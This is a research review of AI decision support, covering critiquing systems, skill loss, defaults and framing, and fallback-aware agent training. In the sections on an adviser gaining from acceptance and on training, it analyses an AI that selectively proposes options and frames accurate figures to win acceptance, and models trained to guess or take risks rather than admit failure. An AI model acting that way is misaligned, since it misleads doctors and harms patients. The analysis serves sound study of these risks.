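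The comparison with a predicted choice did help people learn. People who saw it scored 47% in the later test, significantly higher than the 39% for those who saw the ordinary explanation. Those who decided first scored 43%, which is not significantly different from either. They also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the same kind of comparison beforehand, possibly because being corrected after every answer is unpleasant even when the correction is fair.

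### Programs that criticise a plan

The idea of having a computer respond to a doctor's plan is more than 40 years old. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) describes ATTENDING, a program that took a doctor's plan for an anaesthetic and discussed its risks and trade-offs. Most medical programs of the time imitated doctors' reasoning and so ended up telling them how to practise, which Miller wanted to avoid. Trainee anaesthetists used ATTENDING experimentally.

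A critic can also work with less knowledge than an adviser needs. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critics for fields where programmers can't encode all the relevant knowledge and for users who won't hand over the decision. For example, software programmed only with the rule that patients with weak kidneys need less of a drug can't choose a dose, but it can warn a doctor whose dose looks too high for one of these patients.

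To be useful, such a system has to notice the same problems as experts. *Critiquing*, a study of decision support in emergencies, compared a program called TraumaTIQ with three trauma experts, who commented on 97 real treatment plans. The program made 70% of the comments that at least two experts made, but 48% of those that only one made. The comparison doesn't show whether doctors treat patients better with the program's comments.

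*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) came closer to answering that. It tested a critiquing system on medical technologists identifying antibodies in blood, which hospitals need done before a transfusion. Across four cases, the group with the system misdiagnosed less often than the group without it. If the system had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200,000 tries.

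This is strong evidence that getting criticism from a system is better than getting no help, but Guerlain and colleagues didn't compare criticism with a system that proposes an answer. In the exercise study, participants who decided first and then read the AI's objections did far better than those without AI, but no better than those who saw the AI's suggestion straight away. The two studies' results are compatible, and neither shows that criticising a plan works better than proposing one.

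### A language model as critic

Older critiquing programs needed the plan in a form they could process, whereas a language model can respond to ordinary prose. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ExtendAI, an assistant for choosing investment funds. The user writes down which funds they intend to buy or sell and why. The assistant returns the text with comments inserted in bold, pointing out possible oversights such as overlapping funds. The researchers told it not to recommend particular funds, though in early tests it occasionally did.

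Twenty-one people, nearly all with experience of such funds, made one round of decisions with ExtendAI and another with an assistant that gave recommendations, in random order.

| | ExtendAI | Recommending assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Found it helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Confident in their decisions | 67% | 86% |
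| Satisfied after seeing the results | 67% | 43% |

With ExtendAI, 23% of the trades people made were not in their original plan. With the recommending assistant, 45% of trades came directly from its suggestions. The two percentages measure different things, but they fit the idea that people kept more of their own plan when they had written one. People using ExtendAI took about nine minutes longer, and they spent nearly all of that extra time writing.

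Reicherts and colleagues chose not to run significance tests because the group was so small. The market prices were invented and the task had no right answer, so the study can't measure over-reliance. Participants' satisfaction after seeing the results partly reflects how those prices moved. Participants split evenly on which assistant they preferred.

### Planning while there is time

Pilots can't spend nine minutes writing during a passenger's medical emergency, but they can plan before anything goes wrong. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this in a flight simulator with 32 professional pilots, in four groups of eight. When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. The first group had a table of facts about nearby airports. The second also got AI recommendations once an emergency began. The third got *continuous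 support*, in which the system flagged possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended one. The fourth had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In one scenario, the destination closed and the system favoured Hanover, which was running out of room for more traffic. The system had no data on traffic, so the pilots had to think of it themselves. These are the numbers who chose Hanover without considering traffic:

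| Support | Pilots who overlooked traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of facts only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between one and six is statistically significant. With groups of eight, the study can't show that continuous support is safer than recommendations, but it does suggest that the AI still influences pilots when it doesn't make a recommendation. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, which was a good alternative. Several pilots said the wet runways didn't matter but the red was hard to ignore.

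The benefit of a prepared plan was clearer in the medical emergency. Six of the eight pilots with both kinds of support already had an airport in mind and used the recommendation to confirm it. On average, they decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, who had to check the suggestion from scratch. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

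A plan made in advance is a fallback only for the kind of problem it anticipates. The pilots' preparation was of little use when the destination closed, because they had mostly planned for an urgent landing. Now they had plenty of time and needed an airport close to their destination.

### Evaluative AI

Tim Miller (not the Miller who designed ATTENDING) has proposed a more general form of support without recommendations, called *evaluative AI*. As Reicherts and colleagues summarise it, the system helps people generate and test hypotheses and leaves the decision to them. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask what in the patient's record supports that and what counts against it, then do the same for heart failure. The doctor forms a plan along the way and doesn't have to commit to an answer before getting help.

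The evidence so far is modest. Reicherts and colleagues count the "analyser" in Ma's news-sorting experiment as an example, and Benk and Miller's hypothesis-driven support is similar. Neither made people significantly more accurate than a plain recommendation did.

### Adapting the support to the person

All these methods take time, and not everyone benefits. A system could instead decide case by case how much help to give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to do this in another exercise task. For each question, it could show:

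- nothing
- a fact about one of the exercises, without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button for requesting the recommendation.

The software learned from the records of 142 people who had received these kinds of help at random. It took into account each person's need for cognition, their knowledge at the start, their results so far on similar questions, the topic, and how reliable the AI's answer was. It aimed to maximize

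(1 − *λ*) × accuracy now + *λ* × accuracy later without AI

where *λ* sets how much learning counts compared with getting the present question right.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, the version trained for immediate accuracy led to significantly more correct answers than the alternatives, including always showing a recommendation. In many cases, people using it did better than people alone or the AI alone, according to a 2026 account from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). Learning was harder to improve. The version trained for it produced more learning than the accuracy version only among people low in need for cognition, and only in the smaller experiment.

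The accuracy result probably overstates what such a system could do in practice. The researchers told the software whether the AI was right instead of giving it a real estimate of the AI's reliability. The software could therefore learn to hold back recommendations exactly when they were wrong, which no clinic's software can do. Jabbour's experiment with clinicians also relied on perfect knowledge of when the AI was right.

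None of the four kinds of help asked people to commit to an answer first, so the study is better evidence for varying the help than for planning first. People low in need for cognition also rarely clicked to request help, so a button marked "show the AI's dose" may amount to having no AI for them. A clinic that wanted to vary the help could ask for the doctor's own dose only when the software's answer is uncertain, or in the kinds of cases where that doctor has a good record.

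### Do people keep the skill?

Planning first only helps while people can still make good plans, and someone who always has AI help may slowly lose that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. AI can mark possible ones on the screen.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in all, by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

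The doctors may have lost some skill or attention, but the study can't establish that because nobody assigned the examinations at random. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the season, a general trend or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall. The mix could change if, for example, higher-risk patients were more likely to get the AI-assisted examination. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, also advises caution in interpreting the result.

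*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
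| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss or gain of skill, because neither group's results after they stopped using AI differed significantly from those before they started. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five points, close to the Polish figure. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

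The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were using AI on some patients and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish situation matters more for a fallback, though, because if a hospital's AI fails, its doctors will have been using it until then, and patients can't wait for them to get back into practice.

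Hospitals will struggle to detect a decline using routine results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, they would need over 800 unassisted examinations in each period. The Norwegian doctors each aimed for about 100 per phase, which is too few to conclude much from six of the 13 doing worse after AI and five doing better. Recorded examinations with known polyps would be a faster way to test an individual doctor, though they wouldn't test how the doctor handles the camera.

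One proposal would require chemical plants to show that their staff can run the plant safely for 72 hours without AI. The test would check whether people can keep equipment running, since independent safety systems can already shut it down within seconds. Each plant would write down what triggers switching the AI off and who can order it. Drills would then measure how long operators take to reach stable manual control, against a target such as 30 minutes. When the AI was switched back on, it would at first only advise while people continued to run the plant. The case for the proposal rests on an imagined exercise and on experience in other industries, not on evidence that chemical plants have lost this ability, though the drills would help plants find out whether they have.

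Every day, a dosing clinic could ask doctors to enter a dose before seeing the AI's for one patient in ten, chosen at random. A specialist would later review a sample of those first answers. Doctors would get some practice, and the clinic would have a current record of how good their unaided judgement is. This would take doctors a tenth of the extra time needed to plan first for every patient.

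## How do defaults and wording sway the choice between proposal and fallback?

When a screen shows two doses, their labels and any preselection affect which one people choose, though neither changes how well the doses work. They usually push every decision in the same direction, but doctors in the dosing clinic need to accept the AI's dose for familiar patients and refuse it for unfamiliar ones.

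### Three biases that can pull in different directions

*Status quo bias* is a preference for whatever is already in place. In 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to make choices such as how to invest an inheritance. Some saw neutral descriptions, while others learned that much of the money was already in one of the investments. People chose an option more often when it was the status quo.

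*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that people hesitated to vaccinate a hypothetical child if the vaccine could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *OMIT the Action* that ambiguity about the vaccine's risk increased this reluctance. A doctor considering a new dose proposed by an AI is in a similar position, since its risks are usually less certain than those of the old dose.

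The *default effect* is people's tendency to choose a preselected option. In the 38 two-way choices that Jachimowicz and colleagues analysed, preselecting an option instead of making people opt in to it raised its share by an average of 27 percentage points. The size of the effect varied widely. Of all 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed the reverse. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A preselected AI dose looks like a recommendation and a preselected current dose looks like the status quo, so either could have a strong effect.

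The three biases should affect the clinic's screen like this:

| Screen | Status quo bias | Omission bias | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule labelled "current practice", nothing preselected | Towards the rule | Towards the rule, if changing the dose feels like the more active choice | None |
| Same label, rule's dose preselected | Towards the rule | Towards the rule | Towards the rule |
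| Same label, AI's dose preselected | Towards the rule | Towards the AI's dose, if letting it through feels like doing nothing | Towards the AI's dose |

Suppose that preselecting the AI's dose instead of the rule's raises acceptance of the AI's dose by 27 percentage points for every kind of patient. The success rate then rises by 2.7 points for familiar patients and falls by 5.4 points for unfamiliar ones. Because familiar patients are three times as common, the overall rate rises by about 0.7 points. A company that measured only the overall rate would conclude that preselecting its AI's dose is good for patients, although it lowers the success rate for the quarter who are unfamiliar.

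### When overruling the advice carries a penalty

A recommendation can act like a default even if nothing is preselected. A doctor who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong may face an audit or a lawsuit that a doctor who followed it would avoid. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this as an extra cost. Their main equation is

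*L*′ = *L* + Δ, if the decision goes against the advice and is a mistake

and *L*′ = *L* otherwise. *L* is the real harm from the decision, *L*′ is the loss as the decision-maker feels it, and Δ is the penalty, which can differ between the two kinds of mistake. The penalty might also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains and may treat the advice as the point from which they measure a loss.

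One of their examples is a judge who can detain or release a defendant. Let *c*₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to return to court. If an algorithm advises detention, the judge releases the defendant only if the probability of a bad result, taking the advice into account, is at most

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

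With both costs at 1 and no penalty, the limit is 50%. If the penalty Δ is 2, the limit drops to 25%, so a judge who puts the risk at 40% will detain someone they would otherwise have released.

This wastes the judge's own knowledge. Suppose the judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and releasing the defendant turns out badly if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm advises detention when its number is above a half and release otherwise. These are the shares of wrong decisions when both kinds of mistake cost the same:

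| Advice | No penalty | Very large penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Given in every case | 12.5% | 25% |
| Withheld when the algorithm's number is in the middle third | 8.3% | 13.9% |

The set-up comes from McLaughlin and Spiess, and the percentages are new calculations. When the penalty is very large, the judge simply follows the advice, so the advice is no better than none. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, any advice is worse than none.

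They conclude that an algorithm should withhold advice when its information hardly favours either option, because the judge loses little information and can use their own knowledge without fear of a penalty. In the table, withholding advice reduces error by 4 points without a penalty and by 11 points with one. An algorithm should also recommend an option less often if people are reluctant to overrule that recommendation. The advice that leads to the best decisions can therefore differ from what the algorithm would choose if it decided alone.

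The table assumes that people treat silence as neutral, but the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment may not have done so when the AI deferred to them. The model also doesn't show how large the penalty is in any real hospital or court.

In the clinic, making the fallback visible may not be enough to get the doctor to choose it. Suppose the doctor's penalty for a failed treatment is 1, or 1 + Δ if the doctor had overruled the AI. For an unfamiliar patient, the expected penalty is 0.4 for the AI's dose and 0.2 × (1 + Δ) for the rule's dose. If Δ is above 1, the AI's dose is better for the doctor personally, even if the screen clearly shows that it is worse for the patient.

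### Showing a chatbot's answer by default

An AI system can also reduce people's attachment to the wrong option. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a UK research organisation, gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of decisions that usually trigger biases. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares four groups. One had no AI, one could click to chat with a language model, one was "shown" its advice, and one had a version that asked questions instead of giving answers. The paper describes the "shown" group inconsistently. In one place these people see the model's first answer by default, and in another they have to message it before continuing.

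In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting (the fallback) when a library offered a better room for free (the proposal). Having already paid $300 instead of $30 raised the share who kept the hotel by 29 percentage points without AI, but by only 16 points in the "shown" group. The effect was not significantly smaller than without AI in either of the other AI groups.

In another scenario, people had driven a passenger to the airport by the usually more punctual route. Hearing that the passenger had missed the flight increased switching to the worse route next time by 32 points without AI and by 10 points in the "shown" group. This matters because one bad experience can put people off a good fallback.

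The advice made a third bias worse. People chose between a cheap magazine subscription and an expensive one, and half of them also saw a third option that cost as much as the expensive subscription but included less. Adding this option lowered the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI and about 30 in the "shown" group. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot could explain that the third option was there to make the expensive one look good, and then recommend the expensive one because it was better than the third option.

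These effects are less certain than they look, because 94% of the group without AI finished the survey but only 70% of the "shown" group did. BIT calculates that some of the results could shrink a lot or reverse under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out. The experiment also didn't vary whether the AI's advice was right, so it can't show whether people would have resisted bad advice. When BIT took the chatbot away and gave participants similar problems, the groups no longer differed significantly.

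### Language models that favour inaction

The AI system may have its own omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger bias toward inaction than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. The technology news site 404 Media reports that rewording everyday dilemmas from Reddit changed answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and by between 9.8 and 33.7 points for four models. The researchers also compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases.

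A doctor could run into a bias towards inaction or a bias towards answering "no". If the doctor asks "Should I switch to the AI's dose?", both biases favour keeping the current dose. If the doctor asks "Should I keep the current dose?", the bias towards inaction still favours keeping it, but the bias towards "no" favours switching.

The models in that study are now old. A preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models, including newer ones such as Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5, on 218 dilemmas, each with two versions. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will put the deer out of its misery only if asked to. In the other, the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" has chosen inaction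 both times, but the friend kills the deer only in the second version.

Such double inaction ranged from 6% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small Gemma model. It was 12% for Grok 4.3 and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each of three model families, the larger model did this less often. But a low rate didn't always mean a model was consistent, since Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas.

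The test probably overstates how common the problem is in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. Eight of the models averaged 30% on those dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample from the wider pool. The test also can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", because "no" meant inaction in both versions. It had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether newer models are still more biased than people.

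Lee and colleagues also tried changing the instructions. These are averages for the same eight models:

| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Action in both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue against the answer, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
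| Answer, imagine the opposite default, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Both instructions that asked for a tentative answer first made the bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest the later reasoning may rationalize an early preference for inaction. A developer who adds "now consider the alternative" to a prompt could therefore make the advice less balanced. It is safer to ask about the same choice in both directions and treat conflicting answers as no recommendation.

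AI agents are also influenced by how someone else arranges the options they choose from. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that default, suggested and highlighted options swayed agents more than they swayed people in a prize-hunting game originally designed for people.

### Accurate figures that mislead

A description of the fallback can be accurate and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the clinic's doctors always pick the dose with the higher printed success rate. For an unfamiliar patient, the screen could print any of these pairs without stating anything false:

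| Where the figures come from | AI's dose | Current rule | Doctor picks | Success over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 82.5% | 80% | AI's dose | 82.5% |
| Tests on familiar patients only | 90% | 80% | AI's dose | 82.5% |
| Unfamiliar patients | 60% | 80% | Current rule | 87.5% |

The averages show which dose to use if everyone must get the same one. The doctor is choosing for one patient, so only the last pair shows when to refuse. The figures for familiar patients are the easiest to print by accident, because a developer's test data often come from the same source as the training data. As in the off-switch game, the doctor's veto is worth less when they misjudge what the fallback will achieve.

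Wording can mislead even without figures. Customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The summaries presented the products more positively. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* describes a Yale study in which the framing of even accurate answers about history modestly shifted people's opinions. If a hospital asks a language model to summarise both its protocol and the AI's proposal, the wording of the summaries could similarly tilt the choice without anyone intending it.

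### An adviser that gains from acceptance

Some advisers have a reason to favor the proposal over the fallback. A supplier might earn a fee for every accepted proposal, or a developer might train the software to maximize acceptance. In the clinic, doctors accept 75% of the AI's doses when they see figures for each kind of patient and all of them when they see averages, so such an adviser gains by showing averages. It could also compare the AI's dose with no treatment instead of with the current rule. If 30% of unfamiliar patients would recover without treatment, the adviser could truthfully report "60% against 30%", but this would be a bad reason to abandon the current rule, which works for 80%.

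Knowing about the incentive doesn't fully protect doctors. Economists have shown that someone who controls what information people receive can steer them even if they interpret it perfectly. Park (2026) points out in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI system has this kind of influence when it selects the options and frames the trade-offs.

Suppose half of the clinic's patients are now unfamiliar. Out of every 100 patients, the adviser proposes its own dose for all 50 familiar ones and 25 of the unfamiliar ones, and leaves the other 25 to the current rule. Among the 75 patients who get a proposal, the AI's dose works for 60 (45 familiar and 15 unfamiliar), or 80%. The rule has the same success rate, so a doctor who can't tell the patients apart has no reason to refuse. The adviser gets 75 acceptances instead of the 50 it would get by proposing its dose only where it is better. Overall,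 treatment works for 80% of patients, the same as without the AI. With honest advice, it would have worked for 85%.

The adviser's printed success rate would be accurate here, so checking for false statements would reveal nothing. An auditor would have to break the results down by kind of patient. The calculation shows what a reward for acceptance encourages, but it is not evidence that any adviser in use has learned to do it.

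### Options that an AI won't recommend or doesn't consider

A developer can ask a language model to treat the fallback fairly, but the model may not be flexible enough to comply. Park studies how far an organisation can shift a model's recommendations after the company that built the model has trained it to follow certain values. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its usual recommendation when the wording is neutral. Making the alternative equally likely requires a shift of at least

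½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*)))

on a standard scale of the difference between two probability distributions. This is 0.51 when *p* is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. If the training limits the possible shift to 1, new instructions could reverse the first recommendation but not the other two.

Park tested several models on 20 two-way decisions and found that this training made a Llama model much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave good reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Some rigidity is deliberate, since companies want a model to keep refusing dangerous requests. But a hospital needs to know whether its software would ever recommend the fallback. The hospital can test this with cases where specialists agree that the fallback is better.

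A model may also not consider the fallback at all. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) describe an AI that picks the option it ranks highest from its own interpretation of the menu, which may omit real options or include unavailable ones. Suppose the clinic's menu contains the AI's dose, the rule's dose and a referral to a specialist, and the software never recommends the referral. It may rank referral last or not count it as an option at all, and its recommendations alone may not show which.

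Smaller menus can help show how the software ranks the options. If it recommends the rule's dose when the only alternative is a referral, but switches to the AI's dose when that is added to the menu, then it ranks the AI's dose above the rule's. This inference assumes only that adding an option never makes the software overlook one it was already considering. The clinic could also offer menus with a single option. If the software answers "5 mg" when the only option is "refer to a specialist", it has misread the menu, and its comparisons with referral mean little.

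### Labels, preselection and independent figures

Neutral labels are easy to adopt, but removing the words "current practice" also removes information. A doctor can infer from those words that colleagues have experience with the dose, and perhaps that using it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. A better solution is to name the source of each dose and show its record. The buttons could be labeled "Give 6 mg" and "Give 5 mg" instead of "Accept" and "Reject", so that both choices are visibly actions.

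Leaving both doses unticked removes the pull of a preselected option but adds a click. The size of the effect is uncertain because Jachimowicz and colleagues left out studies that compared a default only with a forced choice. The clinic should also choose what happens if the doctor never answers, based on safety, and show that outcome on the screen. It doesn't need to tick that outcome in advance when a doctor is there to decide.

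Neither change helps much if the fallback's figure is wrong or comes from the wrong patients. The clinic should take that figure from its own records and choose the comparison before it sees the AI's proposals. To estimate an 80% success rate for unfamiliar patients to within five points, with 95% confidence, it would need records of about 250 such patients, or roughly 1,000 patients in all. If a condition is too rare to provide that many, the screen should show a range. The clinic's figures may also be biased, for instance when the people who compile them wrote the rule. An outside auditor could calculate the figures for both doses using the same kinds of patients.

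Better figures don't remove the penalty for overruling the AI, but the clinic could reduce it by reviewing failed treatments the same way whether the doctor accepted or refused the AI's dose. If the doctor's loss from every failure is then 1 + Δ, the expected loss for an unfamiliar patient is 0.4 × (1 + Δ) with the AI's dose and 0.2 × (1 + Δ) with the rule's. The better dose for the patient is again the better choice for the doctor, however large Δ is.

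## How can an AI agent keep a fallback open while it works?

A doctor looking at two doses on a screen can still choose either one, but each action an agent takes can change what people are able to go back to. When an agent runs into trouble, it can stop, restore the earlier state, report failure, or hand the job to a person. Which of these works depends on how far the agent has got.

### A database change, step by step

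Suppose the dosing clinic stores its doses as text, such as "5 mg, with food", and asks an agent to convert them to plain numbers so that its software can check them against safe limits. This invented job has five steps:

| Step | How to restore the earlier state afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Make a backup copy of the doses | Nothing has changed yet |
| 2. Add a new column and fill it with numbers | Delete the new column |
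| 3. Switch the clinic's software to the new column | Switch back and copy over any doses entered since |
| 4. Delete the old column | Rebuild it from the backup and the doses entered since |
| 5. Delete the backup | Impossible, because notes such as "with food" no longer exist anywhere |

When an agent converts a clinic's notes, the clinic can repair mistakes as long as the backup exists. Once the agent deletes the backup, any notes lost in the conversion are gone for good. The deletion is rarely urgent. Keeping the backup for a month costs little and gives the staff time to notice that something is missing.

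If the agent stops halfway through switching the software, some computers will use the old column and others the new one, so two doctors could see different doses for the same patient. This is unsafe even though the agent has done nothing irreversible, so it should complete or reverse the switch before it stops. Restoring the database also doesn't undo effects elsewhere. If the software has already sent a wrong dose to the pharmacy, someone has to phone them to correct it.

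Whether a step is irreversible can depend on earlier steps. If an agent deletes either the old column or the backup, the notes still exist in the other. Deleting the remaining copy destroys them, so checking each command in isolation can't reveal which deletion is dangerous.

### Why training can teach a model to guess

On many tasks, developers train language models with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Admitting failure then earns the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, so guessing is always at least as good as giving up. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, whose wrong guesses can corrupt a database as well as mislead a reader.

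Their starting point is to reward the fallback too:

- success earns 1
- the fallback earns *c*, a number between 0 and 1
- an error earns 0.

The designer chooses the fallback, which could be answering "I don't know", restoring a database or handing the job to another model. A model that maximizes its average reward should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above *c*. This is Chow's rule with a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty.

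### Why ordinary training can collapse

These rewards favour the right behaviour, but ordinary training often fails to produce it because a model's chance of success changes as it learns. If *c* is 0.4 and the model initially succeeds 10% of the time, falling back earns more reward on average than trying, so training makes fallbacks more common. Soon the model hardly ever tries, and it loses the practice that could have made it good at the task.

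*Policy-gradient* training, the usual method, has the model attempt each task several times, then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the reward for a fallback, *c*, is 0.4, and a model attempts a task 16 times, with one success, 12 fallbacks and three errors. The average reward is (1 + 12 × 0.4)/16, or about 0.36. A fallback earns more than that, so the model learns to fall back more often.

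Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity for each task:

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log P(no error)

The score depends only on success when *c* is 0 and only on avoiding errors when *c* is 1. For values in between, the first logarithm matters most for preventing collapse, because it falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero. A model that almost never succeeds therefore gets a very low score, however safely it falls back.

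In practice, the method divides a weight of 1 − *c* among the successful attempts and a weight of *c* among all attempts without an error. In the example, the one success gets 0.6 + 0.4/13 = 0.63, each fallback gets 0.4/13 = 0.03, and the errors get nothing. The average is 0.06. Leaving out a small smoothing constant, these are the scores relative to the average:

| Outcome | Attempts | Ordinary training | GracefulRL |
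|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Fallback | 12 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Error | 3 | −0.36 | −0.06 |

One success in the 16 attempts is enough for GracefulRL to discourage the fallback on this task. If all 16 had been fallbacks or errors, the fallbacks would have scored above average, so the model can still learn to use the fallback on tasks it never solves.

Arora and colleagues also prove that ordinary training has difficulty shifting a model that has collapsed to a single outcome, because the training signal shrinks towards zero as the chance of that outcome approaches 100%. Under GracefulRL, the signal stays strong when the model is stuck on fallbacks or errors. In a simple model with a 1% chance of success, a 98% chance of falling back and *c* at 0.4, the push towards success is about 0.006 with ordinary training and 0.59 with GracefulRL.

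The drawback is that the new formula leads to more guessing than the rewards justify. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and a model's attempts at some task succeed half the time and won't improve. The model would maximize its average reward by always falling back. But the GracefulRL formula is highest when the model attempts the task 40% of the time, and so makes an error 20% of the time.

### Mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper

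In the first test, a small neural network could either solve a maze within 50 steps or walk to a safe square nearby. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.4, networks trained with two common policy-gradient methods soon went there every time. Arora and colleagues tried other rewards with one of these methods. At 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it learned a little and then stalled, and at 0.3 or more it collapsed. GracefulRL worked across a range of values, and it succeeded more often and made fewer errors than two improved versions of ordinary training.

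For mathematics, they trained two small language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model learned five levels of caution at once, set by an instruction added to the problem, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the larger model's error rate was 79.1% at the boldest setting (*c* = 0) and 8.9% at the most cautious (*c* = 0.8), where its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower.

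That is a large drop in errors for a small drop in success, but the model solved few problems to begin with. Its error rate was initially 79.1%, so it solved at most 20.9% of the problems and then lost at least 15% of those correct answers. At the cautious setting, at most two thirds of the answers it still gave were right. If giving up were worth 0.8 of a success, a model that never answered would score 0.80, while this one scores at most 0.76. It makes more sense to use *c* to adjust how cautious the model is than to treat it as the true value of the fallback. A developer should try several settings and measure the errors at each.

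The cautious model's answers also showed its limits more openly. A conventionally trained model would write "I'll guess" in its reasoning and then give the guess as its answer, whereas the GracefulRL model would write that it wasn't confident and answer "I don't know".

Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. *AbstentionBench* collects questions that a model should decline, for example because they leave out essential information. Its main score, F1, combines the share of those questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are right (1 is perfect). The larger model's average rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, though it had trained only on mathematics. A standard chat model of the same size scored 0.590. These are small models, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's leading models abstain.

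Minesweeper is closer to an agent's work, because each move is irreversible. The player uncovers squares on a grid and loses at once by uncovering a mine. Clearing the board within 12 turns counted as success, and surviving without clearing it counted as the fallback. These are the results on 500 new puzzles:

| Training | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for the fallback | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
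| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary policy gradient, *c* = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At *c* = 0.5, the model made about a third as many errors and also won more often. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely kept it in positions from which it could still win. Without a reward for surviving, the model hit mines mostly in the second half of the game, when it was running out of turns and a risky move was its only chance of earning any reward. An agent with a deadline and no credit for reporting failure has a similar incentive to take risks as time runs out.

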